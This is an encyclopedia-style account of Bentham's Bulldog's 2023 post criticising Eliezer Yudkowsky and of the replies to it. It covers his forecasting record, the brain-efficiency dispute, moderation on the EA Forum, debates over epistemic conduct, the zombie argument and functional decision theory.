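# Bentham's Bulldog's "Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong" and the Replies to It

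## What the post claimed, how it was received, and the dispute over its manner

In August 2023, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog published a long criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. Yudkowsky co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and did as much as anyone to spread the worry that an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone. He also wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts about how to think. LessWrong, the forum that grew up around them, is the main meeting place for people who call themselves rationalists. The criticism appeared on the author's blog, on LessWrong, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The two forums share many readers, and Yudkowsky's opinions are influential on both.

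Bentham's Bulldog was a philosophy undergraduate and a former admirer of Yudkowsky when he wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023). In it he recalls reading Yudkowsky "religiously" some two years earlier. He had built a high-school debate case on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, largely because Yudkowsky's posts had persuaded him of it, and he took the title of a 44-part defence of utilitarianism from one of Yudkowsky's phrases. He lost faith because of a pattern he thought he saw. Yudkowsky sounded convincing on subjects Bentham's Bulldog knew nothing about, but on those he did know, he found Yudkowsky's views unreasonable, with perhaps one or two exceptions, and held with near certainty.

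The post argues against deferring to Yudkowsky, which is a milder thesis than its title suggests. Deferring here means giving weight to a claim because of who makes it, without judging the argument oneself. When Yudkowsky rejects what most experts on a subject believe, a reader who does not know the subject tends to suspect that the experts are wrong. Bentham's Bulldog wants that reader to think instead that Yudkowsky's believing X "gives me virtually no evidence about X". He opens with a quotation in which the linguist Paul Postal accuses Noam Chomsky of fakery, but immediately adds that he does not think Yudkowsky is knowingly dishonest. He also says Yudkowsky has probably done more good than harm by raising the alarm about AI.

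He explains the mistake by distinguishing two kinds of thinker. "Innovators" come up with strange and clever ideas but are often wrong. His example is the economist Robin Hanson, whom nobody feels comfortable trusting on every subject. "Systematizers" reliably arrive at true beliefs on many subjects. His example is the blogger Scott Alexander, whose article on the drug ivermectin he is ready to believe without looking into it himself. He says readers mistake Yudkowsky for a systematizer when Yudkowsky is an innovator, well worth reading but a poor source to take on trust.

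Bentham's Bulldog is less clear about how much readers should discount Yudkowsky's views. He writes in one place that Yudkowsky deserves no significant deference on any subject, in the conclusion that readers should take him with many grains of salt, and in the comments that he deserves much less deference than he currently gets. The last claim is far easier to defend than the first, but it depends on how much deference Yudkowsky does get, which, as one commenter on the EA Forum pointed out, Bentham's Bulldog never tries to establish in the post. His own experience is not a clear example of excessive deference. He told another commenter that he had never deferred to Yudkowsky much, but had assumed that Yudkowsky was summarising other people's arguments correctly, and had accepted physicalism (the view that everything, consciousness included, is physical or fixed by the physical facts) on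 the strength of the summary. This is more insidious than deference, because a reader can be misled this way even while weighing every argument for himself.

The post makes three main charges against Yudkowsky. The first is that he misunderstands the argument from zombies, imagined beings that are physically identical to conscious ones but have no experience. The second is that functional decision theory, the account of rational choice he helped devise, recommends absurd acts. The third is that he denies, with unjustified confidence, that pigs and other animals are conscious.

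### The case from track record

Before making its charges, the post argues that Yudkowsky forecasts badly. Most of the material comes from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), in which Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected predictions he considered dramatic and overconfident. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought it would destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human beings, most probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he described the most likely path to powerful AI as "a brain in a box in a basement", meaning that a few programmers with modest computing power would hit on a deep insight and write a program that then rewrote itself. When pressed on the size of the jump, he suggested that the world's economic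 output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week.

Bentham's Bulldog shortens this list and makes two of the forecasts sound more definite than they were. He says Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, but the passage Garfinkel quotes gives 2010 as the latest date for the technology to arrive and leaves open a race between "superweapons and superintelligence". He also dates the team's superintelligence to 2008–2010, but the original gave a range from 2005 to 2020, with those years the most likely. The forecasts failed in both versions. The 2008 debate is more telling, because by then Yudkowsky was in his late twenties and was arguing about the subject on which people now defer to him. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which is closer to what Hanson said.

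Garfinkel attached warnings to his list that matter for how Bentham's Bulldog uses it. He headed it "cherry-picked", said that a fuller survey would surely leave a better impression, and put the chance that he would end up wanting to correct something in it at about 50%. A list of misses chosen because they are misses can show that a forecaster has sometimes been badly overconfident, but it cannot show how often, so it cannot support the "frequently" in the post's title. Garfinkel also drew a smaller conclusion, which applied only to estimates of AI risk. He said that people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the question. That still gives Yudkowsky's opinion a fair amount of weight, whereas Bentham's Bulldog calls it "virtually no evidence".

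### The brain and the Landauer limit

The only part of the track-record argument that Yudkowsky answered was another borrowed criticism, from Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). It concerns the Landauer limit, the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. This minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. This matters to his larger argument because the less efficient the brain is, the more room there is for a machine to do better. Cannell, who says he has long studied neuroscience, deep learning and graphics processors, replied that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth" and did not understand how the limit works.

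Bentham's Bulldog quotes this and then admits that he does not know what the Landauer limit is. He still thinks it worth noting that someone who seems to know the field finds Yudkowsky egregiously wrong about it.

Yudkowsky addressed this point first in his reply in the EA Forum comments. He wrote that after every signal, a neuron has to pump thousands of ions and neurotransmitter molecules back, and that each movement is thermodynamically irreversible. He said it "staggers the imagination" that all this pumping should be part of a computation that nobody could simplify, so any calculation that puts the brain near the limit refutes itself. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Yudkowsky had refuted a claim nobody had made. In the passage that Bentham's Bulldog quoted, Cannell had denied only that the brain is six orders of magnitude from the limit, without placing it at the limit.

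The objection is fair as a reading of that passage, but Cannell's wider position goes much further. In the same essay, Cannell calls biology "incredibly thermodynamically efficient" and says that cells operate directly at the thermodynamic limits, so Yudkowsky had some basis for attributing such a view to him. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a detailed reply to Cannell, had already appeared on LessWrong in April. Cannell had estimated that neurons need about 6,000 electronvolts to perform an analogue operation equivalent to multiplying two eight-bit numbers. That reply argued that physics does not require the operation to be analogue, and that the minimum for a digital multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell also held that erasing a bit reliably takes about fifty times the Landauer minimum, which is true only of a device that dissipates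 the energy it used to hold the bit. Cannell responded that he had always meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to build and the kind the brain is, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He also maintained that Yudkowsky, who blamed ion pumping for the waste, must have been talking about conventional computation too.

Estimates of the brain's efficiency still conflict. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain about six orders of magnitude from the limit, which is Yudkowsky's figure, while *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) finds that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum energy for computing and communication. Most of the gap comes from differences in how the two papers count. The 2025 paper puts the brain at 6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, some 600 times the middle of the range implied by the 2026 paper. It also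 counts 128 bit erasures per operation, where the 2026 paper counts one, and includes only 3 of the brain's roughly 20 watts. Together, these differences account for nearly six orders of magnitude. Anyone who calls Yudkowsky's number an elementary blunder therefore has to defend a particular way of counting.

So this item adds very little to the case against Yudkowsky. Bentham's Bulldog is consistent in trusting a specialist over Yudkowsky, since he advises everyone to do so. But he needed some reason to think that Cannell spoke for the specialists, and "seems to know what he's talking about" is the kind of reason he warns readers against when the confident writer is Yudkowsky.

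### Reception, edits and moderation

The post did badly on LessWrong. Bentham's Bulldog complained that his negative karma there (the running total of readers' votes) restricted him to one comment an hour, which is partly why many objections on that site went unanswered. On the EA Forum the post began well, but the votes swung sharply against it after Yudkowsky replied. Some readers thought he had persuaded people, and others thought his supporters had rallied once he appeared. After the swing, one commenter recorded the post's score as 57 karma on 106 votes, with 116 comments, and called that "decidedly 'mixed'".

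Much of the early hostility was about tone, and on 27 August the author rewrote the most heated passages. He changed "realized it was all bullshit" to "came to conclude that much of what he said was deeply implausible". He also replaced a phrase about exposing "the mountain of falsehoods" on which Yudkowsky's arguments rest with one about pointing out Yudkowsky's many false beliefs. He kept the title and the three charges, and does not seem to have retracted any of them since. In May 2026 the post was still on his blog under the same title, with a short note at the top in which he regrets the tone, but no later correction.

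The EA Forum's moderators meanwhile moved the post to "Personal Blog", a category for posts kept off the front page. The moderator who announced the move granted that the post made good points about overconfidence and deference, but objected to the rhetoric, thought that the contents did not support the title, and said that the connection to doing good was "not that clear". Several users doubted that last reason, given how much the movement's views on AI owe to Yudkowsky. One, whose objection drew 69 upvotes, argued that moderators should set a high bar for acting against criticism of prominent people. The moderators eventually restored the post to the front page. The one who had announced the move admitted to having thought mainly about the inflammatory language and only briefly about relevance. Another, who had pushed hardest for the move, said that he had been wrong about relevance and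 might have overreacted after more than ten years of watching people enjoy hating Yudkowsky.

### Whether personal criticism must come last

Yudkowsky answered the point about the brain and part of the charge about zombies, then declined to go on because the post gives its verdict on him before its evidence. He said this order violates "basic rules of epistemic conduct" because a writer who has to make personal attacks should first make the substantive points that support them. He was dismayed that the EA Forum had upvoted such a post and wondered whether fake accounts were involved. He also told readers that he had taken the author's points in order and found the first ones mistaken, so they should expect the rest to be no better.

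Bentham's Bulldog replied that Yudkowsky had stated this rule without giving a reason. He saw nothing improper in opening a post with the claim that a public figure is often wrong and should be trusted less, if that is what the post argues. He also offered to bet, at 9.5 to 0.5, that a moderator who looked for fake accounts would not find any.

A fuller answer came on 13 September 2023 from Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, in a post called "Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism". Davis accepts the rule as writing advice, because it stops a discussion of some subject from sinking into a quarrel about the people discussing it. His complaint is with the word "epistemic". Here Yudkowsky's reliability *was* the subject, and authors put their thesis first all the time. Nobody would scold a stamp collector for announcing that gummed stamps are better than self-adhesive ones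 before explaining that licking things is fun. Davis asks why the order should affect the accuracy of people's beliefs when the thesis concerns an author and not when it concerns stamps. He adds an awkward precedent. Yudkowsky had claimed that every post in the Sequences follows the rule, yet in 2007 he published "Beware of Stephen J. Gould", which opens by warning readers against the palaeontologist and only then describes his errors. (Davis concedes that the later collected editions left that post out.)

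Max H. (2023), in *Actually, "personal attacks after object-level arguments" is a pretty good rule*, defended Yudkowsky four days later. More people read the beginning of an article than the end, so if a writer puts the attack first, some readers will predictably absorb it without reaching the evidence, and will probably shift their opinion a little even if they mean not to. The rule may also amount to a ban on Bulverism, the fallacy of explaining why someone went wrong before showing that he did. Yudkowsky had defended something close to that in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, though there he was discussing how to argue against an idea. The conditions that make the rule useful did not hold for what Yudkowsky wrote about Gould in 2007, because Gould had died in 2002 and hardly any readers were likely to take offence on his behalf. Max H. also passed on another commenter's advice to write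 separate articles on the separate questions first, and to write the one about Yudkowsky only if those persuaded readers.

Davis answered that if some people won't read to the end, the fault is theirs, and that a writer who arranges an argument to suit them is catering to a bias.

Davis and Max H. disagree less than they seem to. Davis is right that, for someone who reads the whole post, the order doesn't change how strongly the evidence supports the verdict. But more readers stop early, and the order may change what they come away believing, though Max H. admits that he has no experiment to show it. Whether to call a rule about that effect "epistemic" is mostly a question of definition. The practical advice is better than the rule, because readers who already agreed with Yudkowsky about decision theory were never going to accept his views on it as proof that he is unreliable, and LessWrong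 had many such readers.

A commenter under Max H.'s post raised a different worry, that someone who can refuse to engage with critics whenever they break one of his own rules will end up talking only to people who agree with him. Yudkowsky did not have to answer a hostile article at length. But his inference from the first few points to all the others is hard to accept, because the first point was Cannell's, and Bentham's Bulldog had said outright that he could not judge it.

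### Three disputes as a sample

The most damaging objection to the title is that three examples don't show that Yudkowsky is "frequently" wrong. The EA Forum commenter who raised it observed that anyone who writes for decades on many subjects will be wrong about some of them. The commenter also said that the examples weren't clear errors, and would have expected something like a claim that China has 100 million inhabitants. Others added that zombies and the minds of pigs are far removed from AI. One suggested testing Yudkowsky on the claims that were controversial when he first made them and that matter most to his reputation, such as that AI as general as a human mind is possible, that making it safe would be hard, and that people would not keep it locked up.

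Bentham's Bulldog answered that he had picked the subjects he was able to check, which excluded physics and nanotechnology. He argued that decision theory is hardly an obscure subject for Yudkowsky, who has described himself as a decision theorist. He counted about six subjects that he knows a lot about and on which Yudkowsky holds strong views, and said Yudkowsky is "deeply wrong about at least four".

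This is a better reply than his critics allowed. A person who can test an authority in only a few areas, and finds him unreliable in most of them, has some reason to doubt him elsewhere. The procedure would be sound if the areas were typical and the test were independent, but neither is quite true. Trained philosophers disagree about these questions, so a capable thinker could easily reach the conclusions that Bentham's Bulldog rejects, and Bentham's Bulldog himself decides which answers are wrong. Some commenters offered outside judgments. One with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness judged Yudkowsky far too confident on all three subjects, but thought that the post got some of the philosophy wrong and was unfair about the decision theory. Another, who knows physics, reported misleading claims and excessive confidence in that field too. Both comments support "confidently" but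 do little to support "egregiously", and volunteers in a comment thread are no more a random sample than Garfinkel's list.

Parts of the charges can be checked in the way that the critic who brought up the Chinese census wanted. Readers can check against the record whether Yudkowsky reported his opponents' position correctly and whether he had read the evidence on animals before dismissing it. A mistake on either point would count against him whatever the truth about consciousness is.

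The inference from Yudkowsky's alleged errors in philosophy to his judgement on AI is weaker. One commenter noted that disagreeing with somebody about metaphysics says little about their judgement on practical matters, and that Yudkowsky had made the same mistake by treating belief in zombies as a reason to discount a philosopher's other opinions. In 2023 Bentham's Bulldog mostly avoided AI because he considered it outside his expertise. He later reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with methods like today's would cause human extinction. He treated the danger as real but rejected their near-certainty. "Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk", a rebuttal, argued that he had underrated the danger. Most people who defer to Yudkowsky do so on AI, and this exchange dealt with arguments about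 AI that the dispute over zombies and pigs could not have settled.

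## Does the possibility of zombies mean that consciousness does nothing?

Bentham's Bulldog told a commenter that he was 99.9% sure Yudkowsky's answer to the zombie argument fails, compared with about 95% for his view that functional decision theory is wrong. He thinks Yudkowsky badly misunderstood the argument and would have avoided the mistake by taking an elementary class in the philosophy of mind.

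### The argument and the views it leaves open

David Chalmers, the philosopher who has done most with the zombie argument, uses it against physicalism. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We can conceive of a world physically identical to ours, particle for particle, in which nobody has any experience. However long we think about it, no contradiction turns up.
2. If we can conceive of a world in this way, it is possible. The actual laws of nature may rule it out, but those laws could have been different.
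3. So all the physical facts could have been just as they are without anyone being conscious.
4. If physicalism were true, that would be impossible. So physicalism is false.

People who make this argument don't believe that zombies exist. They claim that someone who knew the position of every atom would still have to be told, as a further fact, that people have experiences.

Physicalists usually dispute one of the first two steps. Some say that the zombie world contains a contradiction nobody has noticed yet. Others accept that we can conceive of it but deny that it is possible, just as people could once conceive of water that wasn't H₂O, even though such water was never possible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that if something is impossible, there ought to be a reason. A married bachelor is impossible because the description contradicts itself, and nobody has found a contradiction in the description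 of a zombie.

If the argument works, it rules out physicalism but doesn't settle which alternative is true. Chalmers sorts the alternatives into three types, including interactionism (type D), on which consciousness is non-physical and affects the physical world, and epiphenomenalism (type E), on which it is non-physical but has no physical effects. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates the difference with a toy world of conscious blocks that move right every second, each thinking "I'd like to move right". In the interactionist version the thought causes the movement, while in the epiphenomenalist version it only accompanies it. Anyone watching the blocks would see the same thing in both cases.

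Type F is Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell. Physics describes what matter does (an electron's charge, for instance, is how it pushes and pulls on other things), but not what matter is like in itself. On this view, that inner nature is consciousness, or something from which consciousness is built. A zombie would match us in everything physics describes but differ in its inner nature. Consciousness would still do something, because it would belong to the things that do the pushing and pulling.

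### Zombies who write about zombies

Yudkowsky's *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) starts with the intuition that he thinks attracts people to the idea of zombies. We picture consciousness as an inner listener who hears our thoughts but doesn't produce them, so it seems easy to remove the listener and leave everything else running. He then asks readers to notice their own awareness, think "I am aware that I am aware", and say it aloud, at which point the listener seems to have moved their lips.

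A zombie is an atom-for-atom copy of a conscious person, so zombie philosophers would say the same things and write the same papers about consciousness as ours do. Yudkowsky traces the causes of a philosopher's keystrokes back through the muscles, nerves and motor cortex to the inner monologue in which the philosopher first mentioned consciousness. Every link in that chain is also present in the zombie, so whatever the zombie lacks cannot be what makes philosophers talk about consciousness.

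This leaves anyone who accepts that zombies are possible with the strange view that there is an indescribable redness of red, beyond anything in physics, but that people talk about it for entirely separate, physical reasons. What people say about it is then true by luck. It is also hard to see how they know they are conscious, because the process that leads Chalmers to write that he is conscious leads his zombie twin to write the same thing, falsely. Chalmers discussed this difficulty at length. He answers that having an experience is itself what justifies him in believing that he has it, and the twin has no experiences. Yudkowsky points out that the twin's book contains the same answer.

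This is a very strong attack on epiphenomenalism. Chalmers calls the situation "at once delightful and disturbing", though he doesn't think it fatal. Yudkowsky then asks why anyone who accepts something beyond physics would deny that it has effects. He calls Descartes's belief in a soul that moves the body the simpler approach, although he doesn't share it. But someone who thinks zombies are possible can also hold that consciousness moves the body. This is type D, one of the views that Chalmers says the zombie argument allows.

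### Casper and the vanishing planets

In a comment under the 2008 essay, Chalmers wrote that Yudkowsky had set out to attack the claim that zombies are possible, but had actually attacked the claim that consciousness plays no causal role, which is "a much easier target". The strategy would work if the first claim entailed the second, but Chalmers accepts the first and does not endorse the second. He concludes from the possibility of zombies that type D, E or F is true, and he doesn't favour E over the others. If Yudkowsky had refuted type E, which is epiphenomenalism, that would only narrow the choice to D and F.

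*Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* bases its charge on this comment and adds an example. Casper is a conscious spirit with no body, whom no instrument can detect. Once every thousand years he wishes that some planet would disappear, and it does. If we took Casper away and changed nothing else, the planets would not disappear, so his consciousness does something. But we can imagine another world in which the same planets vanish at the same moments and there is no Casper. Its laws of nature might include one that makes the planets vanish at those times. That world has all the same physical events as Casper's, but not his experience.

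The example separates two easily confused questions: what would happen if consciousness were removed from our world, and whether a world physically like ours could exist without it. If builders take away a pillar, the roof comes down. A crane could have held the roof at the same height instead, but that doesn't show that the pillar did nothing.

Yudkowsky considered something close to Casper in 2008. He imagined a "Zombie Master", a hidden god who makes zombie philosophers talk about consciousness. He ruled it out because the god would have to push some electron off the path that physics gives it, and the zombie world would then differ from ours, unless ours contains a Zombie Master too. An interactionist believes something similar about our world, except that each person's own consciousness pushes the electrons.

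### Whether a zombie must contain every cause

In his 2008 answer to Chalmers, Yudkowsky insisted that the entailment runs in both directions. As he defines it, a zombie world must contain all the causes of anything an outside observer could detect. If consciousness makes neurons fire, then a world with all the causes of the firing contains consciousness, so it isn't a zombie world. He thought it arbitrary to sort the causes into physical and "extraphysical" ones and copy only the physical ones. He considered the resulting world, where zombies would write papers on consciousness "for literally no reason", only half imagined. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the sorting isn't arbitrary for anyone who thinks that some things are physical and others aren't, and that a list of all the physical events leaves out nothing physical.

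In his 2023 reply on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky put the same idea in terms of causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. He argued that a zombie has to duplicate a human's physics "including the causal closure", so that physics includes all the causes of behaviour. In support, he quoted Robert Kirk's entry on zombies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which says that a zombie must have the physical properties that physicalists suppose we have, and must therefore be subject to causal closure.

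Yudkowsky's inference is valid for the zombie he describes. If it contains everything that causes our behaviour but has no consciousness, then consciousness isn't one of the causes. But the argument against physicalism doesn't require a zombie that shares all the causes of our behaviour. In Kirk's wording, the zombie has to be what physicalists *suppose* we are, a being in a closed physical world. If such a being could lack experience, then being like that isn't enough for having experience, and physicalism is false. This leaves open whether our own world is closed, and interactionists say it isn't.

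So the entailment needs another premise, that our own world is causally closed. With that premise, Yudkowsky's conclusion nearly follows. If every movement of a philosopher's fingers has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical consciousness has nothing left to do, unless the movement has two sufficient causes. Only type F avoids this conclusion, by putting consciousness inside the physical causes. Without the premise, the possibility of zombies doesn't show whether consciousness has effects.

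The premise is very plausible. No experiment has shown a neuron departing from ordinary physics, and interactionists must hold that some do, or that physics leaves room for consciousness to act in some subtler way. That is a good reason to reject interactionism, but it comes from evidence about brains, whereas Yudkowsky claimed to find it in the idea of a zombie.

### Objections to the Casper example

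Several LessWrong commenters tried to defend Yudkowsky by attacking the example. The most persistent argued that if consciousness pushes particles around, some formula, perhaps a very complicated one, must describe the pushes. Call this formula Law C, and the laws that physicists hope to find Law P. The zombie world then runs on P and C without consciousness. The commenter asked why we shouldn't then say that P and C are also the complete physical laws of our world, and that consciousness has no effect. In that case, interactionism would be epiphenomenalism under another description.

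Bentham's Bulldog answered that on the interactionist's account, the law includes consciousness as a cause, so removing consciousness would change what happens. The commenter then asked what was wrong with the second description. It describes a possible world, but not the one the interactionist believes in, even though we couldn't tell the two apart by observation. We could also use the same method to describe any cause as doing nothing. When a ball breaks a window, we could write a law that windows of that sort shatter at such times and places, and then add that the ball was merely present. The objection is stronger for philosophers who think causation is only regular patterns among events, because on their view there may be no further fact about which description is right.

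Another commenter objected that the physical facts include why things happen as well as what happens. They argued that adding a clause to remove the planets changes the laws, so the copy is not a physical duplicate of Casper's world. Bentham's Bulldog denied that the reasons things happen are physical facts. He said that if God makes a couch vanish in one world and a basic law of nature does so in another, the two worlds are physically identical because the physical stuff behaves the same way. Many physicalists would reject this, since they count the laws among the physical facts.

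He had a better answer. If complete physical laws govern everything that happens in our world, then a zombie world can have exactly the same laws, without an added clause. If instead a non-physical mind moves some of our atoms, then physicalism is already false. The dispute over what counts as a duplicate doesn't help the physicalist in either case.

A related complaint was that a law making the world behave as if Casper were there just recreates Casper "with one additional layer of indirection". Bentham's Bulldog said that the law reproduces Casper's effects but not his experience. He is clearly right here, since a timetable of when planets vanish would reproduce those effects, and nobody thinks a timetable is conscious. A law that reproduced everything a human being says and does would be far more elaborate, and a physicalist could more reasonably suspect that it contained a mind. But that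 suspicion assumes that anything that reproduces all of a mind's effects also has experiences, which is part of what is in dispute in the zombie argument.

The cleverest objection applies the same reasoning to a table. A table holds up the commenter's laptop, but we can imagine a world where the Flying Spaghetti Monster holds it up instead, sends light into his eyes so that he seems to see a table, and copies the table's other effects. By the zombie argument's reasoning, the table would then be non-physical. Bentham's Bulldog seems not to have answered, but the parallel fails. The zombie world has every particle in the same place as ours, while the monster's world lacks the particles that make up the table. A true parallel would need a world with all those particles arranged as they are and still no table, which nobody can conceive of.

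The commenter's deeper complaint was that people can draw the line around "the physical" wherever they like. If consciousness moved atoms in ways that laboratories could measure, physicists might well add it to their theories, as they once added electromagnetism. An interactionist therefore has to explain why it would still be non-physical. The usual answer is that physics describes only structure and behaviour, and experience is more than that. This is a respectable answer, but a physicalist won't accept it without an argument, and Casper doesn't provide one because the example stipulates that he isn't physical.

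The commenter who proposed Law C gave the best defence of Yudkowsky, dropping the claim that zombies entail epiphenomenalism. If someone writes "my wristwatch is black", and this is true and not just a lucky guess, then a black watch is among the causes of the sentence. Likewise, if Chalmers writes truly that he is conscious, and isn't just lucky, then consciousness is among the causes of his writing it. The commenter also expects physics and neuroscience to explain all of Chalmers's typing without any surprises in the basic laws. If both claims are right, consciousness is one of the physical causes of his typing, because the point about luck rules out epiphenomenalism and the expectation about science rules out interactionism.

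Bentham's Bulldog objected that science has so far explained only physical behaviour, never subjective experience. But the commenter's claim was only about typing, which is physical behaviour. Bentham's Bulldog later said that he followed the reasoning up to the point where it was supposed to rule out zombies. His doubt is fair about type F, and the commenter was tentative there too. If consciousness is the inner nature of all matter, as type F holds, it is present in every chain of causes, but it is hard to see how it could explain why Chalmers writes that he is seeing red on one occasion and that he isn't on another.

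This repaired argument is a serious case for physicalism, but it depends on a prediction about science that Yudkowsky's essay never defends. *Repairing Yudkowsky's anti-zombie argument*, by a LessWrong contributor who agrees with Yudkowsky about zombies, also concludes that Yudkowsky's reasoning doesn't establish what he says it does.

### Whether Yudkowsky described the philosophers correctly

Even if the entailment held, Yudkowsky could have misreported what philosophers believe. Near the start of the 2008 essay, he writes that people who believe zombies are possible deduce from this that consciousness is "extra-physical", and that "the standard term for this position is 'epiphenomenalism'". He adds that this is not a strawman and refers readers to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Kirk writes in that entry that the friends of zombies "may be interactionists". The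 standard term for the view that consciousness is extra-physical is dualism, or more broadly non-physicalism.

Yudkowsky did know about interactionism. His essay discusses Descartes and distinguishes him from the "zombie-ists", because removing a soul that controls the body would leave only the lurching, groaning sort of zombie. The disputed sentence could also be read as using "extra-physical" in a special sense, which he says he will explain later and which turns out to mean having no effects. On that reading he uses the term "epiphenomenalism" correctly, but he still attributes the position to everyone who thinks zombies are possible. Chalmers told him in a comment under the essay that this was wrong.

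In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that he had never meant that philosophers "openly claim that p-zombies demonstrate epiphenomenalism", only that they are confused about what the thought experiment shows. This doesn't match the essay, where he reports what philosophers claim and what they call it, not an implication they have missed. His 2023 account is consistent with his 2008 reply to Chalmers, where he acknowledged that philosophers argue separately for the possibility of zombies and for epiphenomenalism, and blamed them for missing the implication. So he held this view from the time Chalmers corrected him, but in 2023 he presented it as what the essay had said all along.

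Yudkowsky also defended the wrong sentence. To show that he had been accurate, he quoted his definition of a zombie, but Bentham's Bulldog had disputed the passage after it, about the standard term, and not the definition itself.

In 2016 Yudkowsky published a shorter version of the essay, and a note in the original now points readers to it. He dropped the sentence about the standard term and the assurance that there is no strawman. But he still wrote that Chalmers "specifies" that consciousness is epiphenomenal, although Chalmers had told him otherwise eight years earlier.

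Yudkowsky had some excuse for the original mistake, because the passage he quotes from Chalmers's book does sound like epiphenomenalism. Chalmers reasons that because his zombie twin's universe is "fully law-governed" and the same physical processes occur in his own body, the explanation of what he says about consciousness is "independent of the existence of consciousness". This assumes that our world is closed too. A reader who met the zombie argument in this form could easily think closure was part of it.

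### How elementary the mistake was

Bentham's Bulldog calls the equation of zombies with epiphenomenalism an error that "no publishing academic philosopher could make". David Mathers, the EA Forum commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, agreed that Yudkowsky is mistaken, for the reasons the post gives, but called the error quite subtle. He said that far worse confusion is common in undergraduate work, some of which he had marked. He added that many philosophers of mind do think the possibility of zombies leads to epiphenomenalism, given plausible further assumptions, so Yudkowsky had probably read plenty of people who took the step for granted. Bentham's Bulldog conceded that he had exaggerated a bit when he said that no undergraduate would make the mistake.

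Another commenter recalled similar arguments by the illusionists Keith Frankish and François Kammerer, who hold that experience only seems to have the special qualities that make it hard to explain. Philosophers who argue this way know that Chalmers rejects epiphenomenalism and try to show that he can't avoid it. Yudkowsky left out the premise his version needed to be taken seriously, and he told his readers that his opponents already accepted the conclusion. A careful reviewer would have sent the essay back over these mistakes, but neither shows that Yudkowsky had no idea what the debate was about.

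Yudkowsky's conclusion about zombies is common among philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, about 52% of respondents accepted or leaned towards physicalism and 32% towards non-physicalism. 16% called zombies inconceivable, 37% conceivable but not possible, and 24% possible. More than half therefore deny that zombies are possible, as Yudkowsky does, though most of them do so by denying that whatever is conceivable must be possible. The survey had no question about his particular argument, so it can't confirm Bentham's Bulldog's claim that virtually nobody in academia accepts it.

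The figures are more awkward for the way Yudkowsky treats people who disagree. One reason he has given for not reading more philosophers is that they still consider the zombie debate open ("Too slow!"). He has also said that the sort of person who keeps some doubt about physicalism won't be able to follow his reasoning about which creatures are conscious. About a third of the philosophers surveyed lean against physicalism. Yudkowsky dismisses them with an argument that, without its missing premise, refutes only those who think consciousness does nothing.

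## Is functional decision theory irrational?

Bentham's Bulldog begins his second charge by admitting that he knows much less about decision theory than about zombies, and he takes most of his case from two philosophers. He still calls functional decision theory (FDT) "totally bankrupt and implausible", and he thinks its flaws are evident to people who know the subject.

### Three theories and two boxes

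Discussions of functional decision theory usually start with Newcomb's problem. You face two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted your choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone.

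Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice people make. Those who take one box then average 1,000,000*p* dollars, and those who take both average 1,000,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000. One-boxers do better once *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely above chance. At the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume in *Functional Decision Theory*, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

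Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so they take one box. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act with the best expected causal effects, so they take both. They know that one-boxers do better on average, but the opaque box is already full or empty, and their choice can't change that. If the chance that the million is there is *q*, the opaque box alone is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and both are worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so taking both gains you $1,000 whatever *q* is. On this view, one-boxers end up richer only because the predictor rewards irrational people. Bentham's Bulldog, who leans towards CDT, adds that a kind friend who could see into the boxes would always advise you to take both.

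EDT also has a problem case. In one thought experiment, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes some people both to love smoking and to get cancer. Smoking is then evidence that you will get cancer, so standard EDT, unlike CDT, advises against it, even though quitting wouldn't remove the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single decision theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They call the link between these outputs "subjunctive dependence" and illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a good predictor has something like a copy of your reasoning in her head, so an FDT agent thinks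 it could take both boxes and find the million only if the predictor made a mistake. A lesion contains no model of the smoker's reasoning, so FDT treats the link between smoking and cancer as a mere correlation.

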